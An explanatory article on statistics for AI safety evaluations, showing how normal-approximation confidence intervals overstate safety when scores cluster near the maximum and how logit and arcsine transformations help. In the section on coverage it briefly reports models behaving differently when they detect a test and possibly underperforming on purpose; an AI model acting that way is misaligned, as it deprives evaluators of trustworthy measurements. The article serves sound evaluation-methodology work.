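# Confidence intervals for AI safety scores near the maximum: transforming, back-transforming and coverage

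## What does a confidence interval promise for a safety score near the maximum?

A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for a quantity estimated from a sample, such as a poll that puts a party at 40%, plus or minus three points. People who test AI systems for safety send a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) a few hundred prompts, score its responses, and want to know how it would do on the many prompts they did not send. The usual method takes the average score and adds and subtracts about two standard errors, a measure of sampling uncertainty. This works well for a party at 40% but much less well for a model that responds safely to 98 prompts in 100, where the interval can extend past 100%, shrink to a single point, or miss the true value far more often than it should.

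*Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety tests, lists decisions that developers base on the scores, including whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also says that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of tests someone built. Such a claim compares two averages, each from a limited set of prompts. If chance could easily produce the difference, the claim has little support, however good the prompts were.

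### Where the scores come from

In the simplest kind of test, each response either passes or fails. Anthropic (2026) describes one on its Transparency Hub, a public page that summarises tests of its models. The company sends Claude 300 harmful requests about elections, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude should decline the first set and answer the second. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average score is the share of passes. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, advice that accompanies a grant programme, Anthropic asks evaluators to define a pass precisely and to count needless refusals as failures alongside harmful responses.

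Other tests give graded scores. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) brings together five safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. In three of them, with 100, 321 and 450 prompts, a second language model scores each response for harmfulness. Graders may also follow a rubric, such as one from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (fully safe). *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a statistics package for evaluators that handles three common types of data: pass/fail results, continuous scores with fixed bounds, and discrete rubric marks.

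These safety scores all have a highest possible value, the ceiling. It helps to rescale them so that the worst score is 0 and the ceiling, which means fully safe, is 1. On a rubric from 1 to 5, a mark r becomes (r − 1)/4, so a 4 becomes 0.75.

Scores cluster near the maximum because developers train their models to behave well on the kinds of requests these tests contain, and a test that one generation of models often failed may produce few failures in the next. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that the model scored 99.78% on a test of harmful requests and calls the test saturated. In the *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, a long document on testing that accompanied the release, Anthropic explains that it developed several harder tests because the older ones "were nearing saturation".

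Scores from autumn 2026 are also crowded near the maximum. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October, responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests. It refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones, or one in 300, while the older Haiku 4.5 refused none. Anthropic calls the difference "within the margin of error" but doesn't give the margin. On requests that could reinforce disordered eating, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a harmless response 95.64% of the time, compared with 96.89% for its predecessor, Opus 5. Anthropic reports both figures without intervals.

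Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 reports on attacks that hide instructions in web pages for the model to obey. Attackers made ten attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios, and none succeeded when the strongest safeguards were on. The table gives this result as 0%, without an interval, and its caption says that the marks for best and second-best model do not account for the margin of error.

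Some safety tests produce scores further from the maximum. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests and 82.6% of harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. The usual interval works better at these rates.

### From scores to an interval

Two small invented datasets illustrate the calculations. Dataset A is a pass/fail test with 98 safe responses out of 100. Dataset B has 50 graded scores: 45 are 1.0, three are 0.8, one is 0.5 and one is 0.

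Each dataset is a sample from a population of prompts, the full set from which the evaluators could have drawn. The true score is the model's average over that population, and nobody observes it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) likewise treat the items in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Confidence intervals assume that the sample is random, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling even in part, so the population is often loosely defined.

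The mean, the sum of the scores divided by their number, is 0.98 for Dataset A and 47.9/50 = 0.958 for Dataset B. The median, the middle score when the scores are sorted, is 1 in both, and it would still be 1 if a third of the responses were dangerous. The mean is therefore usually the quantity of interest for safety.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores scatter around the mean. It is calculated by squaring each score's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by one less than the number of scores, and taking the square root. In Dataset B, the squares add up to 1.282, and the single response that scored 0 contributes 72% of that. Dividing by 49 gives 0.0262, and the square root of this is the standard deviation, 0.162.

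The standard error estimates how much the mean would vary from sample to sample. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, here 0.162/√50 = 0.0229.

Skewness measures the asymmetry of a set of scores. It is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Skewness is zero for a symmetric set and negative when most scores cluster near the maximum and a few fall far below. Dataset B has a skewness of about −4.8.

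The t interval is the mean plus or minus a multiplier times the standard error. The multiplier comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the standard deviation being an estimate. For 50 scores and a 95% interval, the multiplier is 2.01. The Wald interval for a pass/fail score has the same form, with a multiplier of 1.96. In Dataset A, its standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02/100) = 0.014.

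| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scores | 100 | 50 |
| Mean | 0.98 | 0.958 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.140 | 0.162 |
| Standard error | 0.014 | 0.0229 |
| Skewness | −6.9 | −4.8 |
| Usual 95% interval | 0.953 to 1.007 | 0.912 to 1.004 |

Both intervals extend above the maximum score of 1. Cutting off the excess removes impossible values but doesn't change coverage, because the true score can't be above 1. The overshoot points to a problem with the formula, which extends the interval equally far in both directions even though Dataset B's mean has only 0.042 of room above it and 0.958 below. One remedy is to compute the interval on a transformed scale with no upper limit, then convert its endpoints back to the original scale.

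### Coverage, and which way an interval misses

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method, not any single interval. If evaluators repeatedly drew a new set of 50 prompts from the same population, each set would give a different interval for the same true score. Coverage is the share of these intervals that contain the true score. A 95% method should have 95% coverage, its nominal level, but its actual coverage depends on the scores. Nobody can tell from a single interval whether it contains the true score.

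An interval misses above when it lies wholly above the true score, and misses below when it lies wholly below. In principle, a symmetric 95% interval does each about 2.5% of the time. The two errors have different consequences in safety work. A miss below makes the model look worse than it is, so the developer may spend weeks on needless repairs or hold back a usable product. After a miss above, even the lower end of the interval exceeds the true score, so someone who approves the model because that end clears a threshold has relied on a false assurance.

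When scores are near the maximum, an interval that misses the true score is more likely to lie above it and so overstate safety. Suppose a population had exactly the proportions of Dataset B, so that the true score was 0.958. Scores of 0 and 0.5 together make up 4% of that population, and a sample of 50 contains neither with probability 0.96^50, or about 13%. One such sample has 47 scores of 1.0 and three of 0.8. Its mean is 0.988, its standard error falls to 0.0068, and its t interval runs from 0.974 to 1.002, entirely above the true score.

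When a sample happens to contain few low scores, its mean rises and its spread shrinks, so the interval is both too high and too narrow. About nine in ten of the samples with no score of 0 or 0.5 give an interval wholly above the true value. These misses alone occur in roughly 12% of all samples, nearly five times the intended rate.

Even an interval with perfect coverage measures only sampling error, which comes from having drawn these prompts and not others. It doesn't account for a grader that marks wrongly, prompts unlike those that real users send, or a model that behaves differently under test. The last is a practical concern. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs of treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a choice. *Item Response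 Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) warns that models may deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation.

### How often evaluators report uncertainty

Most published benchmarks come with no confidence interval. Arawjo writes that only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. The figure matches the review by Bean and colleagues, who found that 16.0% of their 445 papers "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". Their finding is slightly narrower than Arawjo's paraphrase, because a paper could report some statistics without using them to compare models. The papers date from 2018 to 2024 and cover benchmarks of every kind, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, the field that studies whether models behave as people intend. The 16% figure is therefore a poor guide to what safety teams do in late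 2026.

Still, other surveys from the period reached similar conclusions. *BetterBench* (2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks and found that most do not report the statistical significance of their results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes error bars as "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests, and names the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models as a recent exception.

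Developers sometimes report a margin. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) on requests that break the company's rules. This figure combines two ways of running the model, which scored 98.45% (± 0.46%) and 99.06% (± 0.36%). The margins are symmetric, as the usual formula would make them, and the overall margin matches the usual rule for the average of two independent results, which is half the square root of 0.46² + 0.36², or 0.29. These margins are narrow enough that all three intervals end below 100%. The same score on only 100 pass/fail prompts would have a 95% Wald margin of about 2.2 points, putting the upper end of the interval at 100.9%.

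Public bodies have begun to ask evaluators to report uncertainty. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government website, includes it among the things evaluators should report, along with limitations and potential sources of error. Arawjo cites similar calls in proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST, but objects that such calls often leave practitioners to choose a method themselves. Arawjo finds that existing concrete advice mostly assumes large benchmarks and relies on approximations such as the Wald interval.

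## When does the normal approximation fail on small or skewed evaluation sets?

The Wald and t intervals both rely on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, if evaluators draw n scores independently from a population with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the distribution of their average approaches a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n as n grows, whatever the shape of the population. The Wald interval uses a multiplier of 1.96 because about 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

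The central limit theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't give a sample size at which the approximation becomes good. It also uses the population standard deviation, σ, which evaluators don't know, so they replace it with the sample standard deviation, s. This makes almost no difference when n is large enough, but it can matter a great deal for a small set of scores near the maximum. Sometimes all the scores are equal and s is zero. More often s is positive but too small, because the population is skewed and the sample happens to include few or none of the rare low scores that create most of the spread.

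### Samples in which every score is the same

Suppose a model passes each of n prompts independently with probability p < 1. It passes all of them with probability p^n. When it does, the sample mean is 1 and the standard error is 0, so the Wald interval contains only the value 1 and misses p. Coverage therefore can't exceed 1 − p^n.

With 100 prompts, the cap on coverage falls from 86.7% at a true pass rate of 0.98 to 63.4% at 0.99 and 9.5% at 0.999. Using a 99% interval or a t multiplier doesn't raise the cap, because the estimated standard error is zero when every prompt passes, so the interval has zero width whatever the multiplier.

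Coverage is capped at 1 − p^n, so a 95% Wald interval can't have 95% coverage until there are enough prompts for p^n to fall to 0.05. That takes roughly 3/(1 − p) prompts. The exact numbers are 149 at a pass rate of 0.98, 299 at 0.99 and 2,995 at 0.999.

When the true pass rate is close to the maximum, perfect scores can cause almost all of the Wald interval's misses. At a pass rate of 0.98 with 100 prompts, the 95% interval misses when the model passes every prompt or fails eight or more, but eight or more failures occur in only 0.09% of samples. Actual coverage is 86.6%, and more than 99% of the misses overstate safety.

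Perfect scores occur in practice. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests. A model that fails one such request in 200 on average would still get a perfect score on 300 of them 22% of the time, but the Wald interval for a perfect score would imply that the true safe-response rate was exactly 100%.

The same cap applies to graded scores if p stands for the share of the population that scores exactly 1. In a population with Dataset B's proportions, this share is 90%, and only 0.5% of samples of 50 consist entirely of 1s. If 99% of scores were 1, 61% of such samples would consist entirely of 1s.

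### Skewed scores

Coverage can be poor even when zero-width intervals are rare. At a true pass rate of 0.95, a model passes all 100 prompts only 0.6% of the time, but the Wald interval still covers the true rate in just 87.7% of samples. Most of the misses come from samples with one or two failures, which make up 11% of all samples. Dataset A has two failures, and its interval starts at 0.953, so it would miss a true rate of 0.95.

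*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) attributes the failure on skewed data to a correlation between the sample mean and the sample standard deviation. The two are independent when the population is normal, but they are correlated when it is skewed, and the correlation doesn't fade as n grows. Hesterberg's examples have a long tail of high values, so samples with low means tend to have small standard deviations, whereas safety scores have a long tail of low values, so samples with high means tend to have small standard deviations.

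The size of the effect depends on the t statistic, which measures how many estimated standard errors separate the sample mean from the true mean:

T = (sample mean − μ) / (s/√n)

If T followed a normal distribution, it would exceed 1.96 in 2.5% of samples. Hesterberg corrects this probability for skewness with an Edgeworth expansion, named after the economist and statistician Francis Ysidro Edgeworth. To first order, it is

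P(T ≤ x) = Φ(x) + γ(2x² + 1)φ(x) / (6√n)

Here P(T ≤ x) is the probability that T is at most x. Φ(x) is the same probability for a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and φ(x) is the height of that distribution's curve at x. γ is the population's skewness, and n is the number of scores. "To first order" means the formula leaves out terms that shrink in proportion to 1/n or faster. When γ is zero, the formula reduces to Φ(x).

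The interval lies wholly above the true mean μ when its lower end, the sample mean minus the multiplier times the standard error, is greater than μ, which is the same as T being greater than the multiplier. At x = 1.96, (2x² + 1)φ(x) is 8.68 × 0.0584, or 0.507. For a population like Dataset B, γ is −4.8 and 6√n is 42.4, so the correction is −4.8 × 0.507/42.4, or −0.057. This lowers the probability that T is at most 1.96 from 97.5% to about 92%, so the chance that the whole interval lies above the true mean, the error that overstates safety, rises from 2.5% to about 8%.

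This figure is an approximation, and here it is too optimistic. The population is simple enough that we can add up the probabilities of all possible samples, and the t interval lies wholly above the true mean about 17% of the time. Samples without a 0 or a 0.5 account for 12 of those percentage points, as calculated earlier. The other 5 come from samples with a single 0.5, no 0 and at most two scores of 0.8. Almost no intervals lie wholly below the true mean, so coverage is about 83%.

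Fifty scores are too few for the formula to be reliable, since it gives a negative probability (2.5% − 5.7% = −3.2%) that the interval lies wholly below the true mean. The formula works better when n is large relative to the squared skewness, and when scores vary continuously instead of taking only four values.

The two corrections have the same size and opposite signs, so to first order they cancel and total coverage stays at 95%. An interval can have the right coverage overall and still miss mostly on one side. Hesterberg therefore objects to judging intervals by total coverage, and argues that an accurate 95% interval should miss 2.5% of the time on each side.

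The confidence interval for Dataset B, which has one very low score among 50, should reach further below the mean than above it, unlike the symmetric t interval. The long tail means that another sample could easily contain more low scores, so a good interval has to allow for the possibility that this sample contained too few. According to Hesterberg, suspecting that the low score was bad luck and that the true mean is higher leads to the wrong interval.

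### How many prompts are enough?

Many statistics courses teach that the normal approximation is good once n reaches 30. Lancaster University's *Examining the Central Limit Theorem* adds the condition that the population is "not strongly skewed", which people often forget. Dataset B is large enough, with 50 scores, but its skewness of −4.8 violates this condition.

Under Cochran's rule, a 95% Wald interval for a mean is reasonable when n is greater than 25 times the squared skewness of the population (Kott and Levine, 2024, *Exploring a skewness conjecture*). Kott and Levine call the rule crude and investigate whether a version of it works for proportions in more complex surveys. They state it for positive skewness, but it applies equally to negatively skewed safety scores, since subtracting every score from 1 reverses the sign of the skewness without changing its square.

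The Edgeworth expansion for T gives the error the rule allows. If n is exactly 25γ², √n is five times the size of γ, so the correction at x = 1.96 is 0.507/30, or about 1.7 percentage points. The interval would then lie wholly above the true mean 4.2% of the time and wholly below it 0.8%. Sugden, Smith and Jones (2000), in *Cochran's rule for simple random sampling*, derive the rule from a similar expansion for the mean standardised by the true standard deviation, then extend it to the Studentized mean, which uses the estimated one. The difference matters because, as Hesterberg notes, the t statistic is twice as skewed as the mean, in the opposite direction.

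Hesterberg sets a much stricter standard, requiring the error rate on each side to be within a tenth of its intended 2.5%, or between 2.25% and 2.75%. Setting the correction equal to 0.25 percentage points and solving for n gives a required sample size of about 1,145 times the squared skewness. For an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2 and is often used to model waiting times, the formula gives 4,578 observations, though in Hesterberg's simulations the number was closer to 5,000. In a set of 1,664 telephone repair times, the t interval was too low 3.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. Bringing that error within a tenth of the target would take about 16 times as many observations.

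The table applies both standards to safety scores, with rounded sample sizes.

| Population | Skewness | Prompts under Cochran's rule | Prompts under Hesterberg's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as Dataset B | −4.8 | 575 | 26,300 |
| Pass rate 0.98 | −6.9 | 1,180 | 53,800 |
| Pass rate 0.99 | −9.8 | 2,430 | 111,000 |
| Pass rate 0.999 | −31.6 | 24,900 | 1,141,000 |

The HELM Safety tests with 100, 321 and 450 prompts would fall short of every figure in the table. Almost no safety test could meet Hesterberg's standard, which is probably stricter than necessary for most decisions. Cochran's rule is more realistic but still requires more than a thousand prompts at a pass rate of 0.98.

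For pass/fail scores near the maximum, both standards reduce to a minimum expected number of failures. The squared skewness is close to 1/(1 − p), so Cochran's rule requires about 25 expected failures and Hesterberg's formula requires more than a thousand. A test with 10,000 prompts but only three expected failures provides very little information about the failure rate.

Both standards also require the population's skewness, but evaluators have only the sample. A sample that lacks the worst scores looks less skewed than the population. Suppose a sample of 50 from the Dataset B population contains 47 scores of 1 and three of 0.8. Its skewness is −3.7, so Cochran's rule appears to require only about 340 prompts. If all 50 scores are 1, the skewness is undefined. The rules are therefore most lenient, or give no answer, for the samples in which the interval is most misleading.

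### Coverage in simulated evaluations

Researchers can check the formulas above by choosing a true score, simulating many datasets from it and counting how often each interval contains it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) did this for language model evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem). In their basic experiment, they drew 100 true pass rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 pass/fail datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in all. When they repeated their experiments across five random seeds, coverage varied by about a tenth of a percentage point.

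They compared five methods:

- the Wald interval, which they call the CLT-based interval
- the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores, here 10,000 times, and uses the spread of the resulting means
- a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely and updates on the data
- the Wilson interval, which uses the standard error implied by each candidate pass rate
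- the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities

Coverage of the Wald and bootstrap intervals fell well short of the nominal level. Even with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. They were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. The Bayesian and Wilson intervals stayed close to nominal coverage even in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide in practice and recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single model's pass rate.

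Much of the Wald interval's failure in the smallest datasets comes from samples where all responses pass or all fail, because the interval then has zero width and misses the true rate. When true pass rates are uniform between 0 and 1, the average chance of such a sample is 2/(n + 1) for n responses. At n = 3 this is 50%, so the interval can cover the true rate at most half the time on average. At n = 100 it is about 2%.

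The average coverage of 92.5% overstates how well the Wald interval works for safety scores. The average is mostly over pass rates in the middle of the scale, where the interval works fairly well with 100 questions. Only about 5% of uniformly drawn pass rates are above 0.95, and only 2% are above 0.98. With 100 questions, coverage is 87.7% at a true rate of 0.95, 86.6% at 0.98 and about 63% at 0.99. Bowyer and colleagues also tested true rates drawn from a distribution centred on about 0.83, and fixed rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 with 3,000 datasets each. They report much the same behaviour, but many safety scores are above 0.95.

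They also show the problem in real results from a 20-question tool-use test and a 15-question mathematics competition, where some models' Wald intervals had zero width and others extended beyond the possible range. Their formula for when an interval extends beyond the range implies that this is common in safety testing. With 100 questions, the interval passes 100% whenever the observed failure rate is above zero and below 3.7%, which covers every score from 97 to 99.

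Arawjo ran a similar simulation with 12 fixed pass rates between 0.02 and 0.98. Four of the 12 are within 0.05 of an end of the scale, a larger share than in a uniform draw, so coverage was lower. The Wald interval averaged 69.1% coverage with 15 items, 80.3% with 30 (the sample size in the textbook rule), 87.5% with 50 and 91.3% with 100. Using a t multiplier with 30 items raised coverage only to 83.5%. In the worst combination of pass rate and sample size, both the Wald and t intervals covered the true rate only 16.6% of the time. Zero-width samples are the likely cause, since they cap coverage at 18.3% for ten prompts at a pass rate of 0.98.

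Results for graded scores varied more. For continuous scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo found that the t interval averaged 91.4% coverage but fell to 37.6% in the worst case. For rubric marks from 1 to 5, it averaged 94.7%, with a worst case of 92.7%. The rubric results offer limited reassurance, because the population closest to the maximum has almost no serious failures and so is mildly skewed. Half its marks are 5, about 44% are 4 and only one in a thousand is 2 or lower. A model that usually scores 5 but occasionally scores 1 would produce much more skewed marks.

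Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results, where the Wald interval did better, with 94.9% coverage at 100 items. Most of those benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or language skills, and many of the models were small, so the scores were probably further from the maximum than typical safety scores. The result supports using the normal approximation on such tests.

### Evaluations with thousands of prompts

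Many evaluators would reply that these problems affect only small tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* bases its standard errors on the central limit theorem, and even Bowyer and colleagues accept that methods based on the theorem are appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples. They don't name a sample size at which the approximation becomes safe, because they think that threshold depends too much on context.

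At a pass rate of 0.98, a model fails about 20 of 1,000 prompts on average, and the 95% Wald interval has 95.0% coverage. However, the interval lies wholly above the true rate in 3.8% of samples and wholly below it in 1.3%, so it overstates safety about three times as often as it understates it.

At a pass rate of 0.999, thousands of prompts are too few for the normal approximation to be accurate. The table shows the upper limit on coverage set by samples that produce a zero-width interval, and the actual coverage of a 95% Wald interval, both calculated from binomial probabilities.

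| Prompts | Expected failures | Cap on coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 86.5% | 86.4% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95.0% | 79.7% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 87.0% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 92.6% |

Adding prompts doesn't steadily improve coverage, which falls when the number of prompts increases from 2,000 to 3,000. With 3,000 prompts, a single failure gives an interval that starts at 0.99901, just above the true rate, so the 15% of samples with exactly one failure all miss it. With 2,000 prompts, the interval for one failure is wider and contains the true rate.

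With 10,000 prompts and a true pass rate of 0.999, almost no samples still produce a zero-width interval, but the sampling distribution remains skewed. The whole interval lies above the true rate in 6.7% of samples, more than twice the intended 2.5%. A pass rate of 0.999 is not extreme for safety work; Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 99.78% on harmful requests. If a model is widely used, one failure in a thousand can mean many harmful responses a day.

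Large benchmarks also often consist of small subtasks. Bowyer and colleagues point out that questions from different subtasks don't come from one population, so the size of the whole benchmark doesn't justify the approximation, and each subtask needs its own interval. A safety test with 3,000 prompts spread evenly over 30 kinds of harm has only 100 for each kind. If the model's true pass rate on one kind is 0.99, a 95% Wald interval for that kind contains the true rate about 63% of the time.

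## How does an interval built on a transformed scale work?

The Wald and t intervals extend equally far in both directions, which suits a scale with no upper limit. A transformation moves the problem onto such a scale. It is a function g that converts each value on the original scale into a value on a new one, and for safety scores a useful g stretches the cramped region near the ceiling. Evaluators build a symmetric interval on the new scale and convert its ends back, in five steps:

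1. Compute the estimate and its standard error.
2. Apply g to the estimate.
3. Multiply the standard error by the slope of g at the estimate, written g'. The result is the standard error on the new scale.
4. Add and subtract the usual multiplier times the new standard error.
5. Apply the inverse of g, the function that undoes g, to both ends.

This is an estimate-level transformation, because evaluators average the scores first and transform only the average. Transforming every score before averaging can estimate something other than the mean.

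The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), is a common choice for pass/fail scores. Here p is the pass rate, log is the natural logarithm, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of a safe response. Dataset A has 98 safe responses and 2 unsafe ones, so the odds are 49 and the logit is log 49, or 3.892. The slope of the logit is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 1/0.0196, or 51.0. Multiplying the standard error of 0.014 by this slope gives a standard error of 0.714 on the logit scale. The interval on that scale is 3.892 ± 1.96 × 0.714, or 2.492 to 5.292.

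The inverse of the logit is e^x/(1 + e^x). It converts 2.492 to 0.924 and 5.292 to 0.995, so the interval for the pass rate runs from 0.924 to 0.995. The Wald interval for the same data ran from 0.953 to 1.007.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta, who compared many intervals for a proportion, compute the standard error on the logit scale directly as the square root of n/(X(n − X)), where X is the number of passes. For Dataset A this is √(100/(98 × 2)), again 0.714. If every prompt passes, n − X is zero, so neither the logit nor its standard error exists and the method gives no interval.

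### The delta method

Step 3 uses the delta method. Over a short distance a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so if the estimate is off by a small amount d, the transformed estimate is off by about g' times d. Because every small sampling error is multiplied by about the same factor, the standard error is too.

The approximation is good when the slope of g hardly changes over the range of likely estimates, but the slope of the logit changes quickly near the ceiling. The delta method gives a change of 0.51 in the logit for one failure more or less in Dataset A. The actual change is a rise of 0.70 when two failures become one, and a fall of 0.42 when two become three. The standard error of 0.714 is therefore rough, and the coverage of the resulting interval needs checking.

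### Converting the ends back doesn't change coverage

Suppose g is strictly increasing, so that g(a) is less than g(b) exactly when a is less than b. Call the true score μ and the ends of the interval on the transformed scale L and U. Then

L ≤ g(μ) ≤ U exactly when g⁻¹(L) ≤ μ ≤ g⁻¹(U),

where g⁻¹ is the inverse of g. The two intervals capture their targets in the same samples, so they have the same coverage. They also miss above in the same samples and miss below in the same samples. If g is strictly decreasing, the ends swap places and so do the two kinds of miss, but coverage is still the same. *Confidence distributions from likelihoods by median bias correction* (2016) uses this property to carry over a whole confidence curve, which displays the intervals for every confidence level at once.

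Any improvement must therefore come from the earlier steps. The interval on the new scale assumes that the difference between the transformed estimate and the transformed true score, divided by the standard error of the transformed estimate, follows a normal distribution. A transformation helps if this assumption is closer to the truth on the new scale than on the original one. The Clopper-Pearson interval makes no such assumption, so it gives the same answer on every scale and a transformation cannot improve it.

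An ideal transformation would make the estimate exactly normal, with a standard error that doesn't depend on the true score. *Confidence distributions from likelihoods by median bias correction* uses a family of distributions, introduced by the statistician Bradley Efron, for which such a transformation exists. Test scores don't fit this family exactly, and for them normality and a constant standard error require different transformations.

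Converting back to the original scale preserves coverage but not averages. Hirose, Ghosh and Oka (2025) point out in *Bias Corrected Variance Stabilizing Transformation for Small Area Estimation* that converting the mean of a transformed quantity back doesn't give the mean of the original quantity. The point estimate to report for Dataset A is therefore still the plain average, 0.98, rather than the midpoint of the converted interval, 0.959, which doesn't estimate anything useful.

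### Why the interval stays in range and reaches further down

The inverse logit of any number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the converted interval can't go above 1, however large the standard error is.

The interval is also lopsided, extending 0.056 below the estimate and 0.015 above it in Dataset A. The two halves have equal length on the logit scale, but a step of a given length on that scale corresponds to a smaller change in the pass rate as the pass rate approaches 1. For a small step, the change is about p(1 − p) times the step's length, and p(1 − p) is 0.070 at the lower end of the interval and 0.005 at the upper end.

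The asymmetry is easier to see in odds. Adding 1.400 to a logit multiplies the odds by e^1.400, or 4.06, and subtracting it divides them by the same number. The interval for Dataset A therefore runs from odds of about 12 to 1 up to about 199 to 1, which correspond to failure rates of 7.6% and 0.5%. The interval extends further below the score than above it, as Hesterberg's argument about skewed data implies it should.

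### Choosing g to keep the standard error constant

A variance-stabilising transformation removes the link between the estimate and its standard error, the cause of the overly narrow intervals that lucky samples produce.

If single scores have standard deviation σ(μ) when the true mean is μ, the standard error on the transformed scale is about g'(μ)σ(μ)/√n. It stays constant as μ changes if g' is proportional to 1/σ, a condition Hirose and colleagues write as [g'(μ)]²σ² = k for a positive constant k.

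For pass/fail scores, σ is √(p(1 − p)), so g' has to be proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). The function with this slope, up to a constant multiple, is the arcsine square root, arcsin(√p). Its slope is 1/(2√(p(1 − p))), and multiplying this by the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) gives 1/(2√n), which does not depend on p.

For Dataset A, arcsin(√0.98) is 1.429 and the standard error is 1/(2√100), or 0.05. The interval on the transformed scale is 1.429 ± 0.098. Squaring the sine of each end gives an interval of 0.944 to 0.998 on the original scale.

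The arcsine scale ends at π/2, or 1.571, which corresponds to a pass rate of 1. An interval can extend past π/2, where the squared sine used to convert it back starts to fall. With 50 passes out of 50, the plain formula gives π/2 ± 0.139. Both ends convert to 0.981, so the interval shrinks to a single value below the observed rate of 1. Evaluators can avoid this by cutting the interval off at π/2 before converting it.

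Brown and colleagues first replace the observed rate with (X + 3/8)/(n + 3/4), which makes the standard error more stable. They write the interval without a cut-off and find that its coverage drops to zero when the true rate is close enough to 0 or 1. With 50 prompts, no result gives an upper end above 0.9993, so the interval can never contain a true rate of 0.9995. The interval performs reasonably well when the true rate is further from 0 and 1.

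No formula ties σ to the mean for graded scores. A pass/fail test with a mean of 0.958 has a standard deviation of 0.201, but Dataset B has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.162. Evaluators can still apply the arcsine to the mean of graded scores, but 1/(2√n) no longer holds, so they have to estimate the standard error from the scores and multiply it by the slope.

### The logit and the log of the failure rate

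Another option is to take the logarithm of the failure rate, 1 − p. The slope of log(1 − p) has size 1/(1 − p), so for Dataset A the standard error on the log scale is 0.014/0.02, or 0.70. The interval on that scale is −3.912 ± 1.372, which converts to failure rates between 0.5% and 7.9%, or pass rates between 0.921 and 0.995.

This interval is almost the same as the logit interval because the logit equals log p − log(1 − p), and log p is close to zero near the ceiling (−0.02 at a pass rate of 0.98). The two standard errors differ only by a factor of p. The interval based on the log of the failure rate is easier to explain, since its limits come from multiplying and dividing the failure rate by one number, here 3.94. These limits always stay above zero, but the upper limit can exceed 100% for a model that fails most prompts.

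Neither of these transformations stabilises the standard error. With 100 prompts, the standard error on the logit scale rises from 0.46 at a true pass rate of 0.95 to 0.71 at 0.98 and 1.01 at 0.99, whereas on the original scale it falls as the rate approaches 1. A sample whose pass rate is above the true rate by chance therefore gets a wider interval on the transformed scale, which is partly an advantage.

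### Removing skewness is a different aim

A constant standard error doesn't guarantee a symmetric distribution. To see what symmetry requires, replace the t statistic, T, with its transformed version:

T_g = √n(g(m) − g(μ))/(g'(m)s)

Here m is the sample mean and s is the sample standard deviation. Approximating g near m by a parabola, and writing g'' for the rate at which the slope g' changes, gives

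T_g ≈ T − (g''/g')σT²/(2√n)

The transformation thus adds a term in T², which bends the distribution to one side. The aim is to bend it by just enough to undo the skewness that T already has. With γ again standing for the population's skewness, the first-order Edgeworth expansion given earlier for T becomes, for T_g,

P(T_g ≤ x) = Φ(x) + [γ + x²(2γ + 3σg''/g')]φ(x)/(6√n)

The part that grows with x² disappears when g''/g' = −2γ/(3σ).

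For pass/fail scores, γ/σ is (1 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)). Integrating the condition gives a slope g' proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(−2/3). The power is −1/2 for the arcsine and −1 for the logit, so the arcsine corrects too little and the logit too much. For a slope with power −a, the bracket in the expansion equals γ(1 + (2 − 3a)x²). At x = 1.96, the bracket is 8.7γ with no transformation, 2.9γ for the arcsine, γ for the power −2/3 and −2.8γ for the logit.

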